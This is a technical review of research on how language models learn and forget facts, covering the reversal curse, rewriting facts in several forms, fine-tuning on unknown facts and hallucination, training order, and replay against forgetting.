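Text that always puts A before B trains only the first version. Answering a reverse question requires *P*(A | B), which can be derived from the other terms, but nothing in training makes the model derive it. *The Factorization Curse* describes the problem more generally as a failure to learn the same joint distribution when its parts come in a different order.

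*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) reproduced the reversal curse with fictional celebrities. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave a name and then a description, then gave it the description and tested whether it ranked the right name above three others. Its accuracy was near zero, while guessing would have scored 25%. It ranked names higher if they had come after descriptions elsewhere in the training data. When the researchers put the whole dataset in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, the model made almost no mistakes.

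The researchers compared how likely the model was to produce each candidate name, without showing it the candidates, so the experiment did not test verification. That may be why the result differs from WikiProfile, where models that saw the options recognised reverse answers at least as well as direct ones.

The most direct remedy is to write the fact in both orders. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), this made forward and reverse accuracy almost identical. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence and draw inferences that connected different documents. Fine-tuning on the expanded dataset brought accuracy on the celebrity test close to that of the model with everything in its prompt.

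*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed sentence has to state the inverse relation, because just swapping the names can make it false. "Alice is Bob's mother" becomes "Bob is Alice's child", not "Bob is Alice's mother". Some inverse questions have many correct answers, so asking who comes from Princeton is a poor test of whether a model knows one person's birthplace.

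Reversing the text automatically takes less work, but the evidence for it is mixed. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that adding reversed text, as Golovneva and colleagues did in 2024, can work but may distort the statistics of the language. *The Factorization Curse* reports that reversing tokens does not solve the problem. This may be because reversing the order of all the tokens also scrambles the names, so the model is never trained to produce them in their normal form.

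Another approach changes what the model has to predict. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to produce complete sentences from copies with parts blanked out. On the fictional celebrities, accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to 45%. When they never blanked out the name that answered the reverse question, accuracy fell to zero, so training has to include predicting that name.

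The two directions also seemed to have separate representations in the model's activations. A trainer should therefore count exposure separately for each direction. Basareh and colleagues found, more optimistically, that models can save space on symmetric relations, but they trained their models on each fact for far longer.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, propose an easier method, which is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the fine-tuning data. These sentences contain no new facts, but with them a 1-billion-parameter model answered 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none without them. Writing out the reverse is still safer for facts that users will ask about in both directions.

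### One fact in several forms

The table shows several forms of training text for the invented fact triplet (Tarvik Bridge, architect, Oona Belmarsh) and the ability that each form should improve.

| Form | Training text | Should improve | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase 1 | The architect of the Tarvik Bridge is Oona Belmarsh. | Both abilities | Mostly generation |
| Paraphrase 2 | The Tarvik Bridge is the work of Oona Belmarsh. | Both abilities | Mostly generation |
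| Paraphrase 3 | People who cross the Tarvik Bridge are using a design by Oona Belmarsh. | Both abilities | Mostly generation |
| Direct question | Who designed the Tarvik Bridge? Oona Belmarsh. | Generation | Generation and multiple choice |
| Reversed question | Which bridge did Oona Belmarsh design? The Tarvik Bridge. | Generation in the other direction | Generation and ranking of candidates |
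| True/false item | Did Ivo Castell design the Tarvik Bridge? False. | Verification, mainly rejection | Not tested separately |

Only Davidson and colleagues measured both generation and yes-or-no verification after training on varied text. They trained their models on ten paraphrases of each fact and no questions, so statements alone are enough to teach both abilities. But they had no comparison group trained on a single wording of each fact, repeated ten times as often, so their results don't show how much the variety contributed or whether it narrowed the gap.

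True/false items need the most care because they may improve verification without helping generation, which would widen the gap. If a name appears only in false statements, the model can easily reject it without knowing the fact, so Ivo Castell should be the architect of another bridge in the dataset. Lampinen and colleagues chose the wrong answers for one of their tests in this way. The training data should also contain as many true items as false ones, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer one verdict. Finally, the trainer can calculate the loss only on "True" or "False", so that the model doesn't practise producing the wrong architect's name.

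A small experiment could supply the missing evidence about which forms narrow the gap. The trainer would randomly divide a few hundred invented facts into groups, one for each combination of forms, and give every group the same number of training tokens. The trainer would then test generation, acceptance and rejection for each group.

### The cost in tokens

Rewriting multiplies the amount of text. EntiGraph produced 350 tokens for each source token. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times the source text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times, although training the smaller model takes less compute per token.

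If a model with *M* parameters writes *D* tokens and a model with *N* parameters trains on them, the total number of operations is roughly

$$C \approx 2MD + 6ND$$

For Han and colleagues' largest run, with a 70B writer, an 8B learner and 700 million tokens, this comes to 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. They estimate that this would take 18.5 hours on one H100 chip running at its theoretical peak, so the real time would be longer. Writing the text accounts for about three-quarters of the operations. Using an 8B writer would cut the total by about two-thirds.

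A smaller model sometimes writes training text as well as a larger one, or better. Han and colleagues found that a 70B writer improved documents but made almost no difference to questions. Lin and colleagues found that an 8B model learned more from its own Active Reading texts than from those of a 70B model (66.3% against 62.3%). Comparing two writers on a small sample is worthwhile before paying for the larger one.

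### Errors in the rewritten text

A rewriting model can add false details or invent relations. Yang and colleagues checked some of GPT-4 Turbo's text by hand and found no errors, but they warn that errors may be more likely with harder material, such as research papers. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 500 articles, about 6% of the extracted facts were wrong. At that rate, about 18 million of the full set of 313 million facts would be wrong.

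Removing the check against the source barely changed the results. PopQA accuracy fell from 29.80% to 29.77%, and SimpleQA from 5.63% to 5.49%. Errors may still do harm that these benchmarks miss, because they test only a tiny fraction of the facts. The check may also have missed many errors, since the same model extracted and checked the facts. An error that gets through then appears in several wordings, which makes the trained model more likely to learn it. For facts such as drug doses, a person or a different model should compare the rewritten text with the source.

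### When the test resembles the training text

Questions in the training data can also make the gap look narrower than it is. If a model practises open questions but never sees yes-or-no questions, part of its improvement in generation may come from learning the open-question format. Adding true/false questions can make the gap look wider, because the model then practises the verification test.

In the biography experiment, the people in the test never appeared in the training questions. A trainer can use the same safeguard by keeping some facts in the documents but out of the training questions and true/false items. If generation improves only for the facts with training questions, the model has learned those answers without getting better at recalling facts from documents. The final test should also use new wordings for both kinds of query.

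## Choose fine-tuning examples the model already knows

Question-answer training teaches a model how to respond as well as what is true, so training on facts the model doesn't know can teach it to guess. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fine-tuning dataset that contains the question "When was John Estes born?" with the answer "1987". If the model learned nothing about John Estes in pretraining, the training rewards it for naming a plausible year, and it may learn to do that for anyone it doesn't recognise.

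Researchers call plausible but false answers *hallucinations*. If a model also starts to hallucinate about facts it could have recalled, its generation gets worse and the generation-verification gap may widen. Most of the experiments measured only errors in generated text, so any effect on verification has to be inferred.

### Sorting facts by the model's own answers

Trainers need to identify which facts a model doesn't know before they can exclude them from fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested a pretrained model on each question using ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories. The share of questions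 in each category is for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from fact triplets.

| Category | Ten most likely answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not needed | 24 |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not needed | 23 |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17 |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36 |

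"Unknown" here means that the model can't generate the answer. The fact may still be stored, like the hidden knowledge described earlier.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried sorting questions by verification, using the probability the model gave to "True" for the reference answer. When verification and sampling labelled the same share of questions unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions that verification had labelled unknown. Sampling is therefore better at finding facts that a model can't produce.

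### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on question-answer pairs, varying the share of unknown facts but not the size of the dataset. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it learned in pretraining. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on a single category, at the best point in training (usually after 5 to 10 epochs) and after 50 epochs.

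| Training examples | All test questions, best point (%) | All test questions, 50 epochs (%) | Highly known test questions, 50 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known test questions wrong. The damage came late because the model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At the best point it had learned few of them, and removing them from a mixed dataset made almost no difference. Across all the datasets, a simple regression predicted test accuracy well:

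$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and each *N* is the number of examples of that type that the model has learned to answer. Learning an unknown example lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it.

The best training examples were facts that the model sometimes got right ("maybe known" facts). Training on these instead of facts it always got right raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts from 60% to 70%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the rest. This matters for the gap because generation has the most room to improve on facts that a model recalls unreliably.

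Familiarity matters even among facts that were all in the pretraining data. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compared two training sets with the same relations and answers. One set had questions about well-known subjects, such as which country Chrysler is in, and the other had questions about obscure ones. On test questions whose answers differed from those in training, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones.

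The difference was larger on less popular test questions, so fine-tuning on obscure facts is a poor way to improve recall of other obscure facts. On history questions from MMLU, fine-tuning on the best-known half of the examples gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the full set and 55.6% for the least-known half. On two other datasets, a random half did only slightly worse than the best-known half, which suggests that including some familiar examples can offset much of the harm from obscure ones.

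### Why the harm spreads

Ghosal and colleagues trace the effect to a shortcut. A model asked for someone's occupation can use what it stored about that person, or ignore the name and give a common occupation such as "actor". If it has stored little about the person, training favours the shortcut. In a simplified one-layer model, they define a fact's *salience*, *S*, as how strongly the subject alone points to the right answer. The model answers wrongly once its attention to the subject falls to

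$$\text{attention to subject} \le \frac{d}{S}$$

where *d* is a constant. Training on low-salience facts lowers this attention for every question with the same relation, and the least salient facts fail first. The Llama model trained on obscure subjects did pay less attention to the names in the questions.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, examine what a model does when it doesn't recognise the subject at all. They propose that it learns one default distribution of answers, the one that best fits its unfamiliar training examples:

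$$P_{\text{default}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the target for example *i* and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer to every unfamiliar example was B or C, in equal numbers. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C.

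*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for the loss of familiar facts. The researchers first reproduced the loss in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When they trained a Qwen model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

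Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers. Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on existing facts by 39 points, while training on a million identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If the problem were only a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names.

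This is good evidence that habit isn't the main cause of the lost facts. It doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, because their account is about answers to questions about unfamiliar subjects, and Kaplan and colleagues tested facts the model had known well.

The interference also suggests a way to teach a format without teaching the facts in the examples. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned only 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on known facts outside the training data. When they instead penalized the model for moving away from an earlier copy's predictions, it learned the new facts and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on old ones. Both methods also limited this loss of accuracy when the researchers trained on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset.

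### Training on what the model believes

A trainer can rewrite answers to fit the model's knowledge instead of dropping whole examples. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared human-written reference texts with texts the models generated themselves. The researchers split each text into single claims and applied either an external filter, which kept claims that a reference document supported, or an internal filter, which kept claims that a classifier on the model's activations labeled true.

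Training on self-generated text with the internal filter gave the most accurate output in all nine combinations of three models and three subjects. For Mistral 7B on biographies, 76.6% of claims were correct, compared with 69.5% with the external filter and 54.9% after training on the reference texts. The internally filtered training data contained more errors than the externally filtered data, so the model's familiarity with the data seems to have mattered more than the data's accuracy.

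Using self-generated text was not enough by itself. When the researchers kept claims from it at random, it beat the reference texts in only six of the nine comparisons. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Stick to What You Know* that unfiltered self-generated answers were no better than the original ones.

The Recall Rewrite method checks whether the model being trained knows each claim in a training answer. A second model writes five questions per claim, and the model being trained answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known.

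After this training, the share of correct claims in biographies of 500 people rose from 36% to 56%. But the model refused to write about 252 of them, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the total number of correct claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Because the model left out facts it could have produced, a user who asked for those facts would see worse generation.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the number of refusals fixed. The share of correct claims in the model's biographies was 39.1% when none of the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 51.8% when all were. Removing only some of the unknown claims therefore barely improved accuracy. The default-answer account would explain this, because a model still learns to make claims about unfamiliar subjects if some of those examples remain. They tested this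 on only one model, and the number of claims per answer also varied a little.

### Teaching the facts before the task

Liu and colleagues take another approach with Prereq-Tune, which makes the facts known before the model practises using them. It relies on LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights θ₀ unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The training has two steps:

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\, D_{\text{know}}) \qquad\text{then}\qquad \min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\, D_{\text{task}})$$

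First, the knowledge weights $\Delta_{\text{know}}$ learn the facts from paraphrased statements. The trainer then freezes them and trains the skill weights $\Delta_{\text{skill}}$ on the task, such as answering questions or writing biographies. Because the facts are already available, this second stage is unlikely to teach the skill weights to guess. Afterwards, the trainer removes the knowledge weights and keeps the skill weights.

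After Prereq-Tune, 45.3% of the claims Llama 3 8B made in biographies of real people were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, even though all of Prereq-Tune's training biographies were of invented people. The biographies it wrote were shorter, with 16 claims instead of 21, but by a rough calculation they contained slightly more correct claims (7.2 compared with 6.8). On short questions the gain was small, from 46.4% to 47.9%.

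Training on the same invented biographies without the first step gave only 15.4%. The invented facts did harm only when the model had not learned them before the task.

A trainer can keep the new facts in the model by leaving the knowledge weights in place. Liu and colleagues trained two sets of these weights on conflicting facts about the same invented people. With either set attached, the model gave that set's answer about 95% of the time, even though the skill weights had never been trained with those people or those knowledge weights.

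### Why adding new facts can still work

Davidson and colleagues trained their models entirely on unknown facts, and most of the models learned both to verify and to generate them. This seems to conflict with the advice to avoid unknown facts, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| Study | Form of the new facts | Exposure to each fact | Starting model | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
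| Gekhman and colleagues | One question with its answer | Once per epoch, for up to 50 epochs | Pretrained only | Generation of older facts |
| Liu and colleagues | Paraphrased statements, then the task | Several paraphrases, then the task examples | Pretrained only | Generation of older facts |
| Davidson and colleagues | Ten paraphrased statements | Ten times per epoch | Instruction-tuned | Generation and verification of the new facts |

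The studies differ most in what they tested. PaLM 2-S also learned its new facts, answering every training question correctly after 50 epochs. The harm was to its older knowledge, which Davidson and colleagues barely tested because they used control questions only to check for invented names where they didn't belong.

Training may also have done less damage to their models because it covered only 150 facts and used unusual names such as "Hoibalbali". Kaplan and colleagues found that both conditions reduce damage. A company adding thousands of facts about people with ordinary names would probably see more interference.

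The stage of training doesn't explain the difference as expected, because Davidson and colleagues added their facts after instruction tuning, later than the others did. Wording and exposure probably matter. Ten paraphrases give a model more ways to link a name to its answer than one repeated question, and statements don't train it to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise. The Prereq-Tune comparison supports teaching statements first, but Prereq-Tune also stores the facts in separate weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

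An experiment could settle this by teaching the same facts as statements to one model and as question-answer pairs to another, with equal exposure, and testing both abilities on new and old facts. Until then, the safer choice is to introduce new facts as varied statements and add questions about them once the model can sometimes answer.

### What unknown facts could do to verification

The closest evidence on verification comes from Kang and colleagues, who trained models to judge whether an answer was correct. In the training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. When all the training answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, the models tended to rate every answer to unfamiliar test questions as correct, and when those training answers were all wrong, the models tended to rate every answer as wrong.

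These were *reward models*, which output a score instead of a written answer, but the result suggests that training on unfamiliar examples can create affirmation bias. True and false items should therefore be balanced among unfamiliar facts as well as across the whole dataset.

Question-answer training on unknown facts might also harm verification through the shortcut that Ghosal and colleagues describe. A model that makes little use of the person's name could accept any plausible occupation, so it would reject fewer wrong ones. The gap may then stay the same even though the model has become worse at both generation and verification. None of these studies tested for this effect with ordinary yes-or-no questions.

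### A procedure for 10,000 questions

The following procedure applies these findings to a dataset of 10,000 short questions. The counts are estimates based on the shares of known and unknown facts that PaLM 2-S had on EntityQuestions.

1. **Collect the most likely answers.** Ask each question with ten different prompts, which takes 100,000 answers. About 4,700 questions will have at least one correct answer.
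2. **Keep those 4,700 for fine-tuning.** Include the 2,300 or so that the model gets right only sometimes, since these were the most useful examples.
3. **Sample the other 5,300 questions.** Take up to 16 samples per prompt, stopping at the first correct answer. About 1,700 questions will turn out to be weakly known and 3,600 unknown.
4. **Leave out the weakly known questions.** These facts are probably stored, so reinforcing the occasional correct answer is a better remedy than many epochs of fine-tuning.
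5. **Decide what to do with each unknown fact.** If users need it, move it to an earlier stage of training as varied statements, then repeat the test before adding the question. Otherwise, drop the question or change its answer to "I don't know".
6. **Stop early.** After each epoch, test known facts that are not in the training data, and stop when accuracy on them starts to fall.

A trainer who plans to treat weakly known and unknown facts alike can skip the sampling in step 3. Otherwise, the number of samples matters, because a model that gives the right answer with probability *p* will miss it in all *n* independent samples with probability $(1-p)^n$. If *p* is 5%, 12 samples all miss the answer 54% of the time, while 160 almost never do. For long answers, the trainer can test each claim separately, as in Recall Rewrite.

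Relabelling can reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly. When Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers to unknown training questions to "I don't know", accuracy on the test questions the model answered rose from 43% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, so the share it got right overall fell to about 36%. The relabelled examples also have to be unfamiliar to the model. When Kang and colleagues gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

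The trainer should test the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning, measuring generation, acceptance, rejection and refusals separately for four groups of facts: those in the training questions, known facts left out of them, facts moved to earlier training, and facts relabelled "I don't know". Control questions are also useful, because *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

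If the model generates fewer of the known facts left out of training but accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones as often as before, the gap has widened. The trainer should then look for unknown facts still in the dataset or stop training earlier. A wide gap on the relabelled facts may be harmless, because the model may still recognise some answers it has learned not to give. If users need those answers, the facts should be taught in earlier training instead.

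## Decide the order of training

A trainer who moves facts to an earlier stage of training also has to decide what comes before and after them. Order affects how soon a model starts to learn facts and how many it still knows at the end of training. Most experiments on order measured only generation. The exception is the continual-learning experiment of Davidson and colleagues, which tracked both generation and verification while the models trained on later data.

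### Starting with fewer people

A model trained from scratch first has to learn that facts about a person depend on the person's name. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in a 44-million-parameter model trained on invented biographies. Learning had three phases:

- **General statistics.** The model quickly learns which employers, cities and universities are common.
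- **Plateau.** For a long time it does no better than a model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual.
- **Individual facts.** It starts to link names to their attributes, and accuracy rises from near zero.

The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needs for recall, where attention is the mechanism that lets it use earlier tokens to predict the next one. Until the model attends to the name when predicting an employer, training on a wrong prediction does little to correct what it has stored about that name.

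To test this explanation, the researchers copied attention patterns from a partly trained model into a new one. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, probably because they made the new model attend to phrases such as "works for" instead of the name.

Showing some people's biographies more often than others' shortens the plateau, because the model must see several biographies of the same person to learn that the answers depend on the name. After the plateau, uneven data is a disadvantage because the model learns the rarest people last. Zucchet and colleagues showed the *i*-th person with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so everyone appears equally often when α = 0. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. The best α for final knowledge was higher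 when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then took up more of the run.

A *warm-up schedule* gets both benefits by training on a subset of the people first and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and about 16 biographies of each, a model trained this way predicted 94.9% of attributes correctly. Training on only 83,000 people and dropping the rest altogether did worse overall. That model got 97.7% of the 83,000 people's attributes right, but this is only 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000.

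The schedule needs no extra data, but the trainer has to choose the size of the subset and when to expand it. If the subset is too small, the model may overfit to it. A simple rule is to expand once accuracy on the subset is clearly above zero. For the largest populations, a long warm-up on many people gave better results, and the best setting may have been outside the range the researchers tried.

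These results come from a small model completing sentences, so they don't show how well it would answer questions or verify facts. A shorter plateau leaves more exposures for learning the facts, which could narrow the gap, but that is an inference. The method is mainly useful for training from scratch. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, its attention patterns barely changed, so an existing language model probably doesn't need this warm-up.

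### Teaching question answering before the documents

Developers usually train a model on new documents and then on questions. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, reversed this order and called the method *pre-instruction-tuning*. The idea is that practice with questions such as "Who edited this film?" will help the model store facts from documents it trains on later. For example, an article about the film *Oppenheimer* may say in the middle that "editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without repeating the film's name, so the model has to link her to the film.

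They trained Llama 2 models on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023. The test questions covered 256 film articles, which were the target documents. They used another 1,720 film articles, each with about five questions, for practice. The table shows the share of test questions that the models answered with an exact match.

| Training | 7B (%) | 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
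| Target documents only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All documents, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All documents and practice questions mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then practice documents, then target documents | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Practice questions and documents together, then target documents | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Practice questions alone, then with their documents, then target documents | 48.1 | Not given |
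| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

Training the model on the practice questions first and then on their documents worked less well because the model forgot the questions. Its accuracy on them fell from almost perfect to 30% while it trained on the documents.

Part of pre-instruction-tuning's advantage over the usual order comes from extra passes over the practice questions. It used three passes, while the usual order used only one, and more passes in the usual order tended to make the models worse. With a single pass, pre-instruction-tuning reached only 33.3% on the 7B model, 3 points above the usual order.

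In a comparison that isolates order better, Jiang and colleagues kept the practice data and the number of repetitions the same and changed only whether each question came before or after its document. When all three copies of a question came together, accuracy was 38.2% with the question first and 27.2% with the document first. Order mattered much less when training cycled through all the practice data three times, returning to both questions and documents each time. Accuracy was then 45.9% with the question first and 43.2% with the document first.

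The practice questions can cover different subjects from the new documents. After practice on other subjects, the 7B model correctly answered 36.9% of the film questions, compared with 23.6% when it trained on the same material in the usual order. It also did better on 93 similar questions that people had asked on Google (29.0% against 21.5%).

This order conflicts somewhat with the earlier advice to avoid question-answer training on unknown facts, because Llama 2 knew little about films from 2023 and so hadn't learned most of the facts in the practice questions. The comparison between methods counts only answers about the new documents, so it would miss any damage to older knowledge. A cautious trainer could take the practice questions from subjects the model partly knows, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this. The facts in the target documents still appear as statements first,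 which fits the earlier advice.

The main drawback is the size of the practice set, which contained almost seven articles for every target article. The benefit may also be smaller for a model that already answers questions well. Davidson and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, most of which learned to generate the invented facts from statements alone. Jiang and colleagues did not test verification, so they can't show whether their method narrows the gap or raises both abilities equally.

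### What later training does to learned facts

A model that can both generate and verify a fact may lose one ability sooner than the other when it is then trained on other data. In the continual-learning phase described earlier, Davidson and colleagues switched the training data from the invented facts to unrelated sentences at four points, from 0 to 12 epochs after acquisition.

Generation collapsed in every model family and at both sizes. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a floor well above generation. This floor was higher in the larger models and with longer training on the invented facts. The experiment measured both abilities, so it showed directly that the gap reopened or widened.

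The collapse happened even though the researchers had cut the learning rate to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value. They didn't mix in any of the original sentences, so the experiment shows what happens without that protection.

Longer initial training is only a partial remedy. Davidson and colleagues report that it keeps verification from falling as low, but this widens the gap if generation still collapses. The extra epochs are still useful in that a model that recognises a fact may need less training to produce it again, though nobody tested this here.

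Loss is more informative at this stage than during acquisition. The models' loss on the original sentences rose as generation collapsed, so a trainer can monitor it as an easy way to detect that generation is failing. The loss does not track verification, which stayed fairly stable while the loss kept rising.

### How much old data to replay

*Replay*, which mixes some earlier training data into later training, is the obvious protection. Two studies seem to disagree about how well it works.

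Zucchet and colleagues took a model that had learned about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on 4,000 new ones. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it knew about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. Replay reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) found that making 1% of the fine-tuning data general pretraining text prevented forgetting, with almost no effect on how well the model learned the new material.

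| | Zucchet and colleagues | Bethune and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 44 million parameters | 41 million to 1.27 billion |
| New data | Biographies of new people | Specialised text, such as maths, emails and code |
| Replayed data | Biographies of the original people | General web text |
| Share of replay | 33–97% | 0.1–5% |
| Measure of forgetting | Loss on the original people's attributes | Average loss on general web text |

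The replay shares for Zucchet and colleagues are calculated from their sampling weights. Even their lowest setting used far more replay than the 1% that Bethune and colleagues recommend, so too little replay cannot explain the disagreement. Model size cannot explain it either, because the smallest models in the two studies were about the same size.

The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Individual facts are a tiny part of general web text, so a model could forget thousands of them with hardly any change in its average loss. Random replay also rehearses very few of them. If Bethune and colleagues' largest model kept its pretraining batch size for all 12,000 fine-tuning steps, 1% replay would revisit about 14 million tokens, or 0.014% of its pretraining data. That may still be enough to preserve the model's general abilities.

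New biographies have the same form as the old ones, so the new names compete directly with stored names. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a very small network without attention layers, which suggests that new associations overwrite old ones in the layers that store facts.

Bethune and colleagues also give a formula for the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

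Here $L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, *D* the number of fine-tuning tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *p* the share of replayed data. The other letters are constants for each type of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size, and replay has the same effect as making the model 1 + *Bp* times larger.

With their constants for mathematics, 1% replay cuts the middle term by about 96%. It cuts the term by only half for English Wikipedia, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia causes little forgetting anyway because its text resembles the pretraining text. Replay is therefore probably most needed when the new material is unlike the pretraining text or the model is small.

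For facts, the safest approach is to use both kinds of replay, with about 1% general text to protect general ability and repeated statements of the particular facts that users need. Repeating the facts takes little compute if the list is short. If the original data is no longer available, an alternative is the penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used to keep a model close to its earlier predictions.

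Training a model further on facts already in its training data is also much safer than introducing facts about new people. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 people who appeared often and 120,000 who appeared rarely, then fine-tuned it on the rare ones. Accuracy on the rare people rose from about 50% to almost 70%, without the sudden drop that new people caused. Trainers who still control the pretraining data may want to include every important entity at least occasionally and add more exposure later.

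None of the replay experiments tested verification. Later training degrades generation more than verification, so replay should help generation more and keep the gap narrower. Repeating the continual-learning experiment with different shares of the original sentences mixed into the later training data would test this.

### Placing important facts late

Another way to avoid forgetting is to put important facts near the end of training, so that little follows them. Later data generally has more influence on a model, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. For example, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses the verb tenses a model prefers to estimate which year it treats as the present. In OLMo 2, that year shifted with the data used in each stage of pretraining.

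But the very end is often a poor place for important facts, because developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. The learning rate controls how much each batch changes the model. With the common AdamW optimiser, which also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, the contribution of the update at step *t* to the final weights is proportional to

$$c_t = \eta_t \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} (1 - \lambda \eta_s)$$

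where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step *t*, λ the strength of the shrinkage (called weight decay) and *T* the number of steps. Early updates fade because many later steps shrink them, while the last updates are small because the learning rate is low.

If the learning rate falls in a straight line from $\eta_0$ to zero, a batch contributes most when about $1/\sqrt{\lambda \eta_0 T}$ of the run remains. With a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, a starting rate $\eta_0$ of 0.001 and $T$ = 250,000 steps, that is when 20% of the run remains. This calculation ignores the content of the updates, so it is only a rough guide. If the learning rate stays constant, the final batches contribute most.

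Experiments support the general pattern:

- *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished models on their own training batches. Models whose rate had fallen to zero had the lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end, while models with a constant rate fitted the final batches most closely.
- *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) inserted the same high-quality data into a different tenth of each training run. The best place was where a finished model had the lowest loss on its training data, which could be well before the end.
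- The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes adding more curated data in the final 10% of training. This gave the best benchmark score when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then dropped. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout, it scored slightly below the same schedule without the extra curated data.

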